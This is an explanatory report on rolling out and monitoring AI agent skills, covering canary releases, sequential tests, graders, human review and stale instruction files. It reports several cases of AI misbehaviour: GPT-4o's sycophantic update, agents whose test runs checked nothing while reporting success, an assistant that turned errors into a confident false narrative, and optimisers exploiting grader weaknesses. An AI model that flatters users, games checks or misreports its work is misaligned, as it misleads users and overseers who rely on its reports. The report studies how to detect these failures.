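Google strongly advises running only one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries can affect each other's results. If each canary takes 13 days, the shop could test about 28 skill changes a year.

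### Checking the results every day

Few teams will wait 13 days before looking at the results, and they shouldn't wait if the skill is doing serious harm. But each look is another opportunity for a significant difference to appear by chance. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated that when two treatments are equally good, a test at the 5% level has an 8% chance of a false alarm over two looks, 14% over five and 19% over ten. If the shop ran 28 canaries a year with skills no better or worse than the old one, ten looks at each would produce about five false alarms, compared with one or two from a single look at each.

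Pocock's remedy is a stricter threshold at every look. If the shop plans ten looks and acts only on a p-value below 0.0106, the overall chance of a false alarm returns to 5%. The shop has to fix the number of looks in advance.

*Always Valid Inference* (2015) proposed p-values for A/B tests that remain valid whenever someone decides to stop. One simple way to allow unlimited looks is to divide the 5% among them, with the share for look $k$ equal to

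$$\alpha_k=\frac{6}{\pi^2}\cdot\frac{0.05}{k^2}.$$

These shares add up to 5% however many looks there are. The threshold is 3% at the first look, 0.8% at the second and 0.03% at the tenth. Leaving the end date open requires these stricter thresholds at later looks. Better methods reduce the extra strictness but don't eliminate it.

Teams with a deadline can use a group sequential design, which divides the allowed error among a limited number of planned looks at the data. *Let Them Peek* (Perini, Garrard and colleagues, 2026) tested one on about 2,000 online experiments at Meta, with daily looks from the fifth day. This design stops an experiment early when the data so far make the final verdict predictable enough. Experiments took 8 days on average instead of 14, although one without a clear early result could run for up to 17. The error rates were consistent with the design's targets, which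 allowed 10% false positives.

The guarantee depends on people following the rule. If a team keeps a version running past the rule's cutoff for abandoning it, the version gets extra chances to succeed by luck. Perini and colleagues therefore recommend that software carry out the decision. They also warn that experiments stopped early overestimate the effect on average, which is another case of the winner's curse.

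Sequential tests can be very fast when there is enough data. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes two canaries at Netflix. In one, the test took about 65 seconds to detect longer waits before videos started, and in the other it took 11 seconds to detect a drop in successful starts. Netflix's earlier method would have taken 30 minutes or more. The tests compare the whole range of waiting times, so they can catch a version that leaves the average unchanged but makes a few people wait much longer. They can also end a canary once any remaining difference is too small to matter.

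The shop can't expect similar speed for its main outcome, because its 1% canary receives about one request every three minutes and each result may take a week to arrive. A sequential test would still let it react within hours if the new skill caused most refund calls to fail.

### What a small canary saves

For a slight fall in quality, a smaller canary may not reduce the number of people harmed. Detecting a 2-point fall takes 6,500 requests in each group. By then, the new skill has left about 130 customers with problems that the old skill would have solved, whether those requests took 13 days or six hours. (A small canary compared with all the remaining traffic does better, with about 70.)

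Delayed outcomes change this, because the shop must wait seven more days after the last of the 6,500 requests to learn whether those customers made contact again. During that week, the new skill keeps handling its share of requests.

| Share of traffic with the new skill | Time to collect 6,500 requests | Customers harmed by then | Further customers harmed in a seven-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13 days | 130 | 70 |
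| 5% | 2.6 days | 130 | 350 |
| 10% | 1.3 days | 130 | 700 |
| 50% | 6 hours | 130 | 3,500 |

Pocock described the same problem in cancer trials, where more patients join while doctors wait to see whether earlier patients' tumours shrink. The shop can avoid most of the extra harm by giving new customers the old skill while it waits.

Small canaries also help when the time it takes to detect a fault doesn't depend on the number of requests. Suppose the new skill fails on every request and someone notices after an hour. A 1% canary would have failed about 20 customers by then, and a full release about 2,100. Google assumes a fixed detection time when it describes the damage as directly proportional to the traffic exposed.

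A slow release also delays the benefit of a better skill. If the new skill is 2 points better than the old one, a full release would solve almost 13,000 more problems over 13 days than keeping it at 1%. A sensible plan for the shop is therefore a short 1% canary to catch severe faults, followed by a much larger A/B test to measure small differences, with a pause while the outcomes arrive.

Some release schedules finish before the outcomes are known. According to *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026), the hosting company Vercel releases to 5%, then 10%, 25% and 50% of users, with six hours at each stage. On that schedule, the shop's new skill would reach everyone after one day, six days before the first seven-day result. If the skill were 2 points worse, about 225 customers would be harmed during the stages and another 1,000 each day after that.

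### GPT-4o's flattery and Cloudflare's outage

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT because it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the offline tests generally looked good and that the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users.

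OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because the test measured the wrong thing. OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other signals, and the update had been trained partly on such ratings. Success in the test was therefore weak evidence that the update was good for users in other ways. The support shop would have the same problem if its optimiser and its A/B test both relied on satisfaction scores, because a skill that promised refunds too readily could score well in both.

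Unlike a skill release, the update involved retraining the model and combining several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. A skill edit usually affects a narrower range of requests. It is unclear whether a slower rollout would have revealed the flattery, since OpenAI recognised the problem only after two days of widespread use. OpenAI now plans to block launches over behaviour problems even when the A/B results look good.

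A closer match to a skill release is a short instruction that Anthropic added to Claude Code's system prompt in April 2026. It limited text between tool calls to 25 words, and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic reports in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that several weeks of internal testing had found no regressions. After the release, one test in a broader set showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days after adding it. Detecting a 3-point fall from 80% in live use would take about 2,900 requests per group, so a brief, small canary could easily have missed it. Anthropic has promised gradual rollouts and a waiting period for changes that might make the model less capable.

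Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, had a different kind of failure on 5 December 2025. It was gradually rolling out a change to protect customers from a newly discovered security flaw (Cloudflare, 2025). An internal testing tool did not support the change, so engineers turned the tool off through a configuration system that sends changes to every server within seconds. On an older part of the network, this triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years, and the affected websites returned errors.

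The failure lasted from 08:47 to 09:12 UTC and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves. Automated alerts came within three minutes, but engineers did not reverse the change until 09:11. If the change had gone first to a random 1% of servers, about 0.3% of traffic would have failed.

Like a configuration setting, a skill file can often reach every user without going through the release process for code. A harmless-looking edit can also expose a fault elsewhere, for example by making the agent call the refund tool with an empty field. But Cloudflare's servers returned error codes that monitoring software could count, while a bad skill often produces a fluent wrong answer. A short canary release therefore protects much better against a failure like Cloudflare's than against most harmful skill edits.

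By 2026, Cloudflare had begun rolling out most configuration changes gradually, with health checks and automatic rollback. One of its systems updates free customers first, which protects the most critical traffic. This can't replace a randomised trial, though, because free customers may use the service differently from paying customers.

### Current practice and when a lighter process is enough

Agent teams already use similar stages. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* describes how Nubank starts new versions on 1–5% of traffic while the team watches satisfaction, errors, transfers to staff and the share of problems solved without staff. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a recommendation to move agents through replay, a sandbox, a canary and independent review before wider release. InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation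 to AI Agent Observability* (2026) describes a new Datadog feature that lets engineers compare agent versions on production traffic.

Tools make it easier to split traffic, but the team still has to choose which outcome to measure, how large a fall to tolerate and how long to wait. Lonkar recommends fixing these criteria before the canary starts and giving someone explicit authority to stop it. The skill also has to stay the same throughout. If an optimiser rewrites it halfway through, the earlier results describe a different skill, and the team has to restart the count.

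The full process makes little sense for a skill that few people use and that can do little damage. Suppose 20 employees make a total of 40 requests a day to a skill that formats meeting notes. Even if the requests were split evenly between the two versions, detecting a fall from 80% to 78% would take 325 days. It would be more useful to replay some old requests, tell the employees about the change, read every result for a few days and keep the old file.

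The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cloudflare’s latest outage proves dangers of global configuration changes (again)* similarly argues that building staged releases for configuration slows down product development at smaller companies. The argument is strongest when users can easily see and correct mistakes. A small company whose agent issues refunds or deletes records still needs to limit or approve those actions, even if it has too few customers for a useful A/B test.

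Lonkar proposes sorting changes into risk levels before testing them. A change of wording that leaves tools and permissions alone might need only a short canary release, while one that affects payments might need human approval and a longer trial. The length of an edit is a poor guide to its risk, since a one-word change to the currency unit could make every refund wrong.

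## How would anyone notice that a released skill is failing?

A customer asked a retail support agent to cancel a 33-dollar order four hours after placing it. The agent replied that cancellation was free and promised a full refund. Its instructions set a 5-dollar fee for cancelling after two hours, so the refund should have been 28 dollars. *Learning agent skills from production traces* (Komma, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft blog post, describes this as a real case. The system logged no error, and the response time was normal. The mistake was visible only in the trace, the record of the request and of the agent's reasoning, tool calls and answer. Other traces from the same week contained the same mistake.

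A fault like this can easily go unnoticed through a staged release and for months afterwards. The table lists five signals that might reveal one in the support shop's refund skill.

| Signal | Usual delay | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool errors | Minutes | Failed refund calls, missing scripts | A valid call with the wrong amount |
| Automatic grading of live traces | Minutes to hours | Mistakes that the grader's criteria cover | Mistakes outside those criteria |
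| Human review of a random sample | Days | Most mistakes that are visible in a trace | Rare mistakes |
| Complaints and repeat contacts | Hours to weeks | Mistakes that customers notice and mind | Mistakes in the customer's favour |
| Final outcomes, such as refunds paid | Days to months | Financial losses, whoever benefits | The cause of the loss |

### Errors that software can count

Tool errors are cheap to monitor, and so is the share of conversations that reach a proper end. *GAUGE* (2026) tested this completion rate on agents that researchers had deliberately made worse. The rate correlated at 0.87 with a reliable measure of success, compared with 0.80 for a full evaluation with AI judges. It worked well because the damaged agents tended to break off conversations early. Failures of meaning can occur in completed conversations, as the 33-dollar promise would have, so detecting them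 still needed an AI judge, at about 0.60 dollars per decision.

An agent can also turn a technical error into a normal-looking answer. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant that wrote a daily digest from stored notes. A malformed character made some requests fail, and a script saved the error messages as if they were notes. The model then wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had not happened, and the system sent it to the user as usual.

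Wu documented 22 silent failures in this system over eight weeks. They lasted from 13 hours to 60 days, and a person reading the output found about 70% of them. The system had 4,286 unit tests, but these figures don't show how well the tests worked, because Wu counted only failures that automatic checks had missed. The system was also small and its operator received its output every day, whereas the shop's staff don't see what the agent tells customers unless they check.

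### What an automatic grader misses

An AI grader can read all 50,000 of the shop's daily conversations. Microsoft's *Improve production agents with closed-loop evaluations in Microsoft Foundry* (2026) describes several such checks on live traffic. They test whether the reply fits the information the agent had, whether the agent followed its instructions, and whether it chose suitable tools. The second check could have caught the refund mistake, since the fee was in the instructions.

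But some graders catch very little. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch of conversations, the agent's automatic quality check caught 2 of the 9 recurring problems that human review had confirmed. In a batch of 100, it reported no failures, while people confirmed 23 defects.

The AI grader flagged many of the problems. In 220 conversations, it wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, 114 of which concerned the customer's basket or order confirmation. But it could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, and it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The check that could block a release did not use these scores. It covered only crashes and a few fixed rules. In one test conversation, the customer mentioned a dairy allergy and then told the agent to confirm the order anyway. To judge the agent's reply, the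 grader would have had to compare the allergy with what was already in the basket.

If the shop knows its grader's error rates, it can correct the reported failure rate. Let $a$ be the share of conversations the grader flags, $s_e$ the share of real failures it flags, and $s_p$ the share of sound conversations it passes. The estimated true failure rate is

$$\hat\pi=\frac{a+s_p-1}{s_e+s_p-1}.$$

If a grader flags 10% of conversations, catches one failure in five and raises no false alarms, the estimated true failure rate is 50%. If it also wrongly flags 5% of sound conversations, the estimate is 33%. If it flags nothing, the estimate is zero or less whatever the true rate, so a weak grader's report of no failures is no evidence that the agent is working. Zhang and colleagues studied one agent in generated conversations that over-represented difficult cases, and their grader would probably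 have caught a larger share of problems in ordinary traffic.

Even a weak grader can detect a rise in failures quickly if it checks every answer. Suppose it catches 20% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 1% of correct ones. If wrong answers rise from 5% to 8%, the flagged share rises from 1.95% to 2.52%, which the shop could detect after about 4,000 requests, or two hours. But if the grader misses all the new mistakes, the flagged share falls slightly, to 1.92%, because those mistakes replace correct answers, 1% of which would have been wrongly flagged.

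Corrections may also stop working when the agent changes. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared AI judges' verdicts on successive versions of coding agents and on two customer-service agents. In the coding comparisons, applying a correction measured on the old version raised the error from 3.8 to 19.5 points. One judge reversed a nine-point difference between the customer-service agents because it penalised a procedural habit that had no effect on the official score.

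Microsoft designed the graders in Foundry, its platform for building agents, to run during development, before release and on live traffic, so that scores are comparable across the three. But a grader that missed a mistake before release will probably miss it afterwards too. Independent checks are safer, and so is testing the monitoring itself. Wu broke something on purpose to see whether a check would fail, and found 67 checks that had been running empty code for months and passing every time. The shop could likewise insert a few conversations with wrong refunds into its monitoring and see if anyone gets an alert.

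### How long human review takes

Suppose staff read 100 random traces a day and normally find a policy error in 5% of them. A new skill raises the true rate to 8%. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detection, they need about

$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

traces, where $p_0=0.05$ and $p_1=0.08$. That is about 380 traces, or four days of reading. In those four days, the skill would make about 6,000 more errors than usual. The calculation assumes that the shop knows its normal rate well and tests once, so daily testing would need a stricter threshold.

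Other circumstances make detection slower.

| Situation | Traces needed | Days at 100 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Errors rise from 5% to 8% on all requests | 380 | 4 |
| Same rise, but reviewers notice only half of all errors | 790 | 8 |
| Same rise, but only on refund disputes, a fifth of requests | 8,500 | 85 |
| Same rise on disputes, with staff reading only disputes | 380 | 4 |
| Old and new skills compared, with an unknown normal rate | 830 from each | 17 |

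Reviewers miss errors. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently check the same 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common.

The table also shows why a single overall sample is a poor way to watch a skill that handles a fifth of requests. After releasing a refund skill, the shop could spend most of its reading time on disputes for a few weeks and keep a smaller sample of everything else. Very rare errors would still take far too long to find, so the shop also needs fixed rules for particular actions, such as a program that recalculates the cancellation fee for every refund.

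### Complaints and money

A customer who expects 33 dollars and receives 28 may complain when the money arrives, perhaps a week later. If the agent pays out 33 dollars, which is 5 dollars too much, the customer has no reason to complain, and satisfaction scores might improve. Only the shop's accounts would show the loss. If this happened to 500 customers a day, the shop would lose 2,500 dollars a day, which could look like ordinary variation in refunds unless someone compared each payment with the policy.

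Complaints still matter because they can reveal problems that nobody thought to look for. The shop can also count repeat contacts within seven days, which includes customers who never complain formally. But each count takes seven days to complete and leaves out customers who give up.

### Finding the cause

Suppose the share of requests the shop's agent solves falls from 82% to 78% in one week. It would be tempting to run the optimiser on the failures straight away. Microsoft recommends first separating faults in the agent's configuration from three other causes:

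- **Tool outages.** If the refund service is timing out, engineers have to repair it. Rewriting the skill could teach the agent to work around a service that will be back tomorrow.
- **A changed mix of requests.** The new skill does worse on disputes, so if they grow from 20% to 30% of traffic, the overall share falls to 78% although the skill performs exactly as before. The shop may need better instructions for disputes, but the release did not cause the drop.
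- **A changed grader.** An edited grading prompt or threshold can lower the score without any change in the agent. The shop can check by grading a few hundred saved traces from before the drop again. If they also score four points lower, the grader is responsible.

Several causes can occur at once and affect each other. For example, when refund calls fail, customers write again, so an outage also raises the share of disputes. Counting only each customer's first message about a problem avoids most of this confusion.

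If none of the three explains the drop, the fault may be in the skill, another instruction, the model version or the harness. A dated record of every change narrows the search, and so does checking the facts the skill depends on. Microsoft's *Turn Agent Insights into Improvements* describes an AI tool that finds recurring problems in traces, and warns that the tool's findings need investigation and don't prove a diagnosis.

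Replaying the failed requests with the unchanged agent is a useful next step. Some failures will not happen again, because outputs vary and the data may have changed, so if they are absent after an edit, that does not show the edit worked. The replay has to use test copies of the tools, because, as Microsoft points out, an evaluation run can alter connected systems even if nobody releases the new version.

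### Keeping some customers on the old skill

A before-and-after comparison mixes the effect of a skill with everything else that changed. Suppose the shop replaces its old skill, which solved 78% of requests, and in the same week a fault in a courier's tracking service lowers any skill's success rate by six points. The new skill, which would otherwise have solved 82%, solves 76%. Compared with the week before, the release seems to have lowered the success rate by two points.

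If the shop had kept a random group of customers on the old skill, that group's solve rate in the same week would have been 72%. The new skill is therefore four points better, and the courier's fault caused the whole decline. Random assignment gives both groups the same mix of requests, apart from any difference the skills cause. The shop must also use the same model, tools and grader for both groups. The random audits of releases described earlier rely on the same comparison.

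With 5% of traffic on the old skill, the shop could detect a two-point difference after just over a day of requests, plus a seven-day wait for repeat contacts. With 1%, it would need six days of requests plus the same wait. If the new skill really is four points better, keeping 5% of traffic on the old one would leave about 100 more problems unsolved each day, and keeping 1% would leave about 20 more. Keeping customers on the old skill makes no sense if the release corrected a dangerous mistake.

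The comparison doesn't reveal faults that affect both groups equally, such as an outdated return deadline in both skills. As with a canary release, the shop has to watch each group's error rate as well as the difference between them. The old skill also becomes a less useful reference over time, since staff may update tools without maintaining a file that only 5% of customers use.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

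Claude Code users complained for several weeks in March and April 2026 that it had become worse. Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three separate changes, including the instruction limiting answer length described in the previous section.

| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Days live | What happened before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | 34 | Tests showed slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks |
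| Bug that repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning after an idle hour | 26 March | 10 April | 15 | Code reviews and several kinds of test found no fault |
| Instruction limiting answer length | 16 April | 20 April | 4 | Several weeks of tests showed no regressions |

Anthropic didn't add the instruction until mid-April, so it can't have caused the complaints in March. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported on 14 April that some of the company's most prolific users were unhappy. By then Anthropic had corrected the first two problems and had not yet released the third. Public complaints can come so long after a fault that a team suspects the wrong change.

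Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback. Its tests and its staff's use did not reproduce the problems. The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general but inconsistent decline. Finding and confirming the reasoning bug took more than a week, partly because two unrelated changes hid it during testing. InfoQ (2026) adds that staff often used different builds from the public.

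Slow detection caused only part of the delay. Soon after the first change, users said Claude Code seemed less intelligent, but Anthropic initially responded by making the effort setting easier to see. Most users kept the new default, and the company restored the old one only after more complaints.

Anthropic says users who sent specific, reproducible examples made it possible to find the faults. According to InfoQ, Stella Laurenzo published an independent analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files with 234,760 tool calls, which showed that Claude Code had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing code first. Anthropic's account does not confirm all of her claims, but the symptoms in the two accounts match closely. An analysis like hers can show that behaviour changed, but without a comparison group it is harder to rule out that the work itself changed.

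Anthropic found the problem with the length instruction differently. During the investigation, it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed the 3% drop. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to continue testing the effect of individual lines. More of its staff will use the public version, and instructions meant for one model will apply only to that model.

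Keeping a small random group on February's settings might have distinguished the product's decline from ordinary variation sooner. It would have helped only if the measure used could detect the problems users were complaining about, and it would not by itself have identified which change caused the decline.

### When live failures go back to the optimiser

Live traces are useful to an optimiser because they contain failures that a test author may not have imagined. InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026) describes a system that connects traces, expert comments and evaluations to an optimiser for instructions, skills and model choice. Microsoft's *Agent optimizer in Foundry Agent Service overview (preview)* still advises against using that optimiser for production workloads.

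Komma and colleagues describe a related tool that turned the cancelled order into a section of a skill on cancellation requests. An analyst model has to support each lesson with a quotation from a trace, and the tool discards quotations it can't find there. On Microsoft's internal benchmarks, the resulting skills raised agents' scores by an average of 9.2 points. A developer decides whether to use a new skill.

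Once an optimiser has used a trace, that trace is training data and can no longer serve as a clean test. When there are enough source conversations, Microsoft uses one group to propose changes and another to check them. Otherwise, its tool may use the same failures for both, and the tool reports this limitation. Anyone who uses the second group to choose between candidates still needs a separate test set.

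The shop reviews 100 traces a day, or about 3,000 a month. It could set aside 780 at random, enough to detect a four-point gain in a paired comparison, and give the rest to the optimiser. It should split the traces by customer and incident so that near-copies don't end up in both sets. The reserved traces should include successes and keep each kind of request as common as it is in live use. Microsoft's tool for building datasets from traces filters out repetitive messages, which suits an optimiser that needs varied examples but would distort an estimate of how often the live agent fails.

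If the optimiser and the monitoring use the same grader, separate traces are not enough, because a candidate that exploits the grader's weaknesses will score well on fresh conversations too. People should grade at least part of the reserved sample, and the shop should compare refunds paid with refunds due, using a calculation that the optimiser cannot change.

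## Can out-of-date skills be found and repaired before they fail?

In July 2026, the developers of pyflow, a tool that analyses program code, moved some of its tests to a new folder. The project's AGENTS.md, an instruction file that coding agents read when each session starts, still gave a test command with the old location. For *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) planted small bugs in pyflow and asked agents to fix them. The agents used the outdated command in 78 of 80 runs. The command found no tests, but the agents often passed its output through a second program, so the system reported success. In 19 of the 40 runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5, the agent's first check of its fix ran no tests.

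The agents nearly always fixed the bug anyway, so monitoring outcomes would not have revealed the problem. Sonnet needed about two extra tool calls per run, a third more than with the correct command. Later sessions would need the same extra calls, because no agent in the study corrected AGENTS.md. That file is not a skill, since agents load it for every task, but a skill can go out of date in the same way.

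A team can check a skill's assumptions about the world without waiting for bad outcomes. In pyflow's case, a short script that looked for the folder could have found the problem on the day the tests moved.

### Which assumptions to check

A simple checker could look up every web address, version number and file name in a skill and raise an alert whenever one changed, but many of the alerts would be false. Suppose a skill contains the comment "written when version 2.1 was current" and a command that installs exactly version 2.1 of a package (a pinned dependency). If the package's publisher withdrew version 2.1, the checker would flag both lines, but only the command would fail.

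Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, built a checker called SkillGuard around this difference. It works in four steps:

1. It collects everything in the skill that refers to the outside world, such as packages, addresses, versions and settings. Fifteen groups of text patterns find the explicit mentions, and a language model adds assumptions expressed in ordinary prose, such as the format of a tool's response.
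2. The language model decides whether the procedure depends on each item or merely mentions it.
3. SkillGuard checks only the items that the procedure depends on. It compares them with a list of known changes or, if there is no list, with live sources such as package registries and the responses of web addresses.
4. If a check fails, a model receives the skill, the failed assumption, the passage that contains it and, where available, the new value. It then edits the skill.

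The second step is fairly accurate. On 200 mentions that people had labelled, 89.5% of those SkillGuard marked as necessary really were, and it marked 83.4% of all the necessary ones.

### How many outdated skills the checks find

To test SkillGuard, Fan and colleagues created DriftBench, a set of 880 pairs, each matching a skill with either a change or no change.

| Part of DriftBench | Pairs | What changes |
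|---|---|---|
| Generated drifts | 174 | An AI model proposed a change that breaks an assumption |
| Real drifts | 107 | A package registry or changelog recorded such a change |
| Identical controls | 49 | Nothing |
| Formatting controls | 300 | Only the layout of the skill |
| Value controls | 250 | A value changes, but the procedure still works |

The 250 value controls are the hardest to classify correctly, because a checker that flags every new version number will raise false alarms on them. Human reviewers checked a random fifth of the pairs and found none wrongly labelled as drift or no drift.

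SkillGuard raised no false alarms on the 599 controls, which puts the true rate on similar cases below about 0.6%. Automated checks without the filter had a 40% false-alarm rate and found only 30% of drifts. Fan and colleagues do not state whether the 40% comes from the same 599 controls, so the two false-alarm rates may not be directly comparable. SkillGuard found 76% of known drifts with the best of five language models and 24% with the weakest. The 76% corresponds to 32 of 42 drifts, so its 95% interval is wide, from 62% to 88%.

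If a company had 100 skills and 10 were out of date, SkillGuard would flag about 8 skills at the rates above, all correctly. The unfiltered checks would flag 39, and only 3 of those would be out of date. Staff who had to read 36 false alarms would probably soon start ignoring the flags.

Evidence from real projects also suggests that a missing file or folder is often harmless. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) checked 41,090 file and folder locations listed in AGENTS.md and similar files. About 5% did not exist, but the paper estimates that only 2.2% of all the locations were real errors. If a checker had flagged every missing location, more than half of its alerts would therefore have been false.

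SkillGuard found fewer problems when nobody told it what had changed. Fan and colleagues ran it on 49 real skills after recording which ones were out of date. It flagged 14 skills, 12 of which were on the list, for a precision of 86%. A later review concluded that the other two were also out of date. But SkillGuard missed 10 of the 22 skills on the list. Of the 35 skills it did not flag, 29% were out of date, compared with 45% of all 49, so a clean result is only weak evidence that a skill is still correct.

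### What the checks and repairs miss

SkillGuard can't detect a change in behaviour that leaves names and versions unchanged. For example, the support shop's refund tool might start including delivery charges in every refund while its name, address and version stay the same. Finding that fault requires a trial refund. In Fan and colleagues' comparison, a simulated method that ran each skill in a complete working environment found every drift with no false alarms, but few teams have such an environment for every skill.

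The live checks also rely on public sources, and no package registry contains the shop's deadline for returns. Someone at the shop would have to write a check that compares the deadline in the skill with the one in the current policy, and similar checks for currency units, courier names and anything else that only the shop knows.

Failed checks help with repair because they show the model where to look. When Fan and colleagues told a model only that a skill was out of date, it repaired 2 of 20 skills (10%) in one round. When they gave it the failed assumption and its location, it repaired 25 of 32 (78%). When they gave it a plain description of the change, it repaired 12 of 20 (60%), and the difference between 60% and 78% could be due to chance. Most of the benefit may therefore come from telling the model what changed, in whatever form.

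The 78% repair rate covers only the drifts that SkillGuard found. It found and repaired 25 of all 42 drifts, or 60%. It repaired none of the three changes to how users log in, which required a new procedure rather than just a new value.

These repair figures come from a check that compares only text, passing a repair if the new value appears in the skill and the old one is gone. Suppose the refund tool switches from dollars to cents. A repaired skill could say "cents" everywhere and still have the agent copy the amount from the order, where it is in dollars. It would pass the check, but every refund would be far too small. The check can also reject a correct repair that uses different wording.

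### Updating skills after a software release

A single new version of a program can invalidate many lines of a skill. Version 2.3.0 of Flask, a framework for building websites, removed a setting called FLASK_ENV. One skill for Flask used the setting in a reference table, its written instructions and a script, so all three needed editing.

In *Repo2Skill-Evo*, Duan, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can make such updates. They took 105 releases from 57 software projects and prepared a set of skills for the version before each release. The agents received these skills and the official patch, which lists every change to the project's code, and had to correct the outdated lines without changing the rest. The median set of skills had 92 outdated lines.

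Let $G$ be the lines that the patch shows to be outdated and $R$ the original lines that the agent changed or deleted. Recall is the share of outdated lines that the agent changed, and precision is the share of its changes that were to outdated lines. The F1 score combines them:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{|G\cap R|}{|G|},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{|G\cap R|}{|R|},\qquad F_1=\frac{2\,|G\cap R|}{|G|+|R|}.$$

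An agent can get a low F1 by editing too little or too much. For example, if a set has 92 outdated lines, a cautious agent that changes 30 lines, 24 of them outdated, has 80% precision but only 26% recall, for an F1 of 39%. One that changes 260 lines, 80 of them outdated, has 87% recall but only 31% precision, for an F1 of 45%. The cautious agent leaves most of the outdated advice in place. The other agent rewrites 180 lines that the patch didn't affect, and may damage some of them.

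Agents both missed outdated lines and changed lines that were not outdated. MiniMax-M2.5, which had the lowest average F1 at 29.9%, changed only 22.6% of outdated lines. It often ran out of its 50 turns, and in a fifth of its runs it changed no existing lines. GPT-5.4 changed 74.6% of outdated lines, more than any other agent, but on average it edited 2.8 times as many lines as were outdated, and its F1 was 58.8%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest F1, at 69.7%. All six models are older than today's strongest ones, which may do better.

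Missing the right files explained only part of the agents' errors. On 20 of the hardest releases, Duan and colleagues told the agents which skill files needed changes, and the average F1 rose from 32.8% to 45.0%. The agents still had to work out which lines a change in the code had made wrong, including lines that never named the changed function.

The score measures whether an agent edited the right lines, not whether the new text was correct. Two AI judges assessed the finished skills separately and gave the best agent 7.5 and 7.9 out of 10. Nobody ran tasks with the repaired skills, so their effect on an agent's work is unknown.

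The benchmark also doesn't show how often skills go out of date, because Duan and colleagues chose releases that were likely to affect the skills and left out any that did not. Studies of AGENTS.md and similar files give a rough idea of the rate for related material. Ghimire and Damian's 2.2% error rate is per location, and the average project in their study had 12 locations. If errors were independent, about a quarter of projects would have at least one. They also cite a study that found outdated references to code in 23% of 356 repositories.

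Developers often correct such errors themselves. They fixed 61% of the locations that had become wrong in Ghimire and Damian's data, mostly in the same update that moved the files. Company projects may get less attention. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of AI configuration files had never changed after their first version, though an unchanged file can still be correct.

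A team that can't repair a skill quickly could remove it. On ten of the projects, Duan and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 did about equally well with up-to-date skills (8.7 out of 10) and with only the source code (8.6), but reading the source took five times as many tokens. Removal therefore makes sense where the agent can look up the current facts. It still makes more work for the agent, since in the pyflow experiment Sonnet needed as many tool calls with the test command deleted as with the outdated one. An agent that can't look up the shop's refund deadline would have to guess it or pass the customer to staff.

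### Errors that survive later updates

A skill used for a long time is updated many times, and a mistake in one update can carry over into the next. *Agent Skills Under Change* (Yuan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) introduces LifecycleSkillBench to measure this. Each change in the benchmark comes with affected tasks, which the agent can complete only if the skill adapts, and protected tasks, which worked before and should still work. If the shop's refund tool switched to cents, refunds would be affected tasks and order-status questions would be protected ones.

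An update counts as a full success only if it meets four conditions, each scored 0 or 1:

$$J=R\times K\times B\times X.$$

Here $R$ means that every affected task works again, $K$ that every protected task still works, $B$ that the agent obeys the new rules, and $X$ that it delivers the required output. Rejecting a bad update preserves the old skill but does not count as a success if the affected tasks still fail.

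Yuan and colleagues also ran four sequences of 16 updates each, in which the model Qwen3.7-Plus maintained a structured record of facts, tool definitions and rules. When the model rewrote the whole record at every step, the record was correct after 56 of the 64 steps. All eight failures came from a single wrong field, which appeared at step 8 of one sequence and stayed until the sequence returned to its starting state at step 16. The error also got into a version saved for rollback. Someone who checked only the lines each update was supposed to change would have missed the error from step 9 onwards.

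With a controller called CoordinateClosure, the record was correct after all 64 steps. The controller labels each edit as a change to a fact, a tool interface, an execution requirement or a policy, and specifies which parts must stay the same. It then follows declared dependencies to find related text. For example, if the currency unit changes, the worked examples must also be checked. The full design then replays affected and protected tasks and keeps the old version if any check fails or gives no clear result. In these sequences, the controller used 42,225 tokens, compared with 958,833 for complete rewriting, mainly because it did not copy the whole record for every small change.

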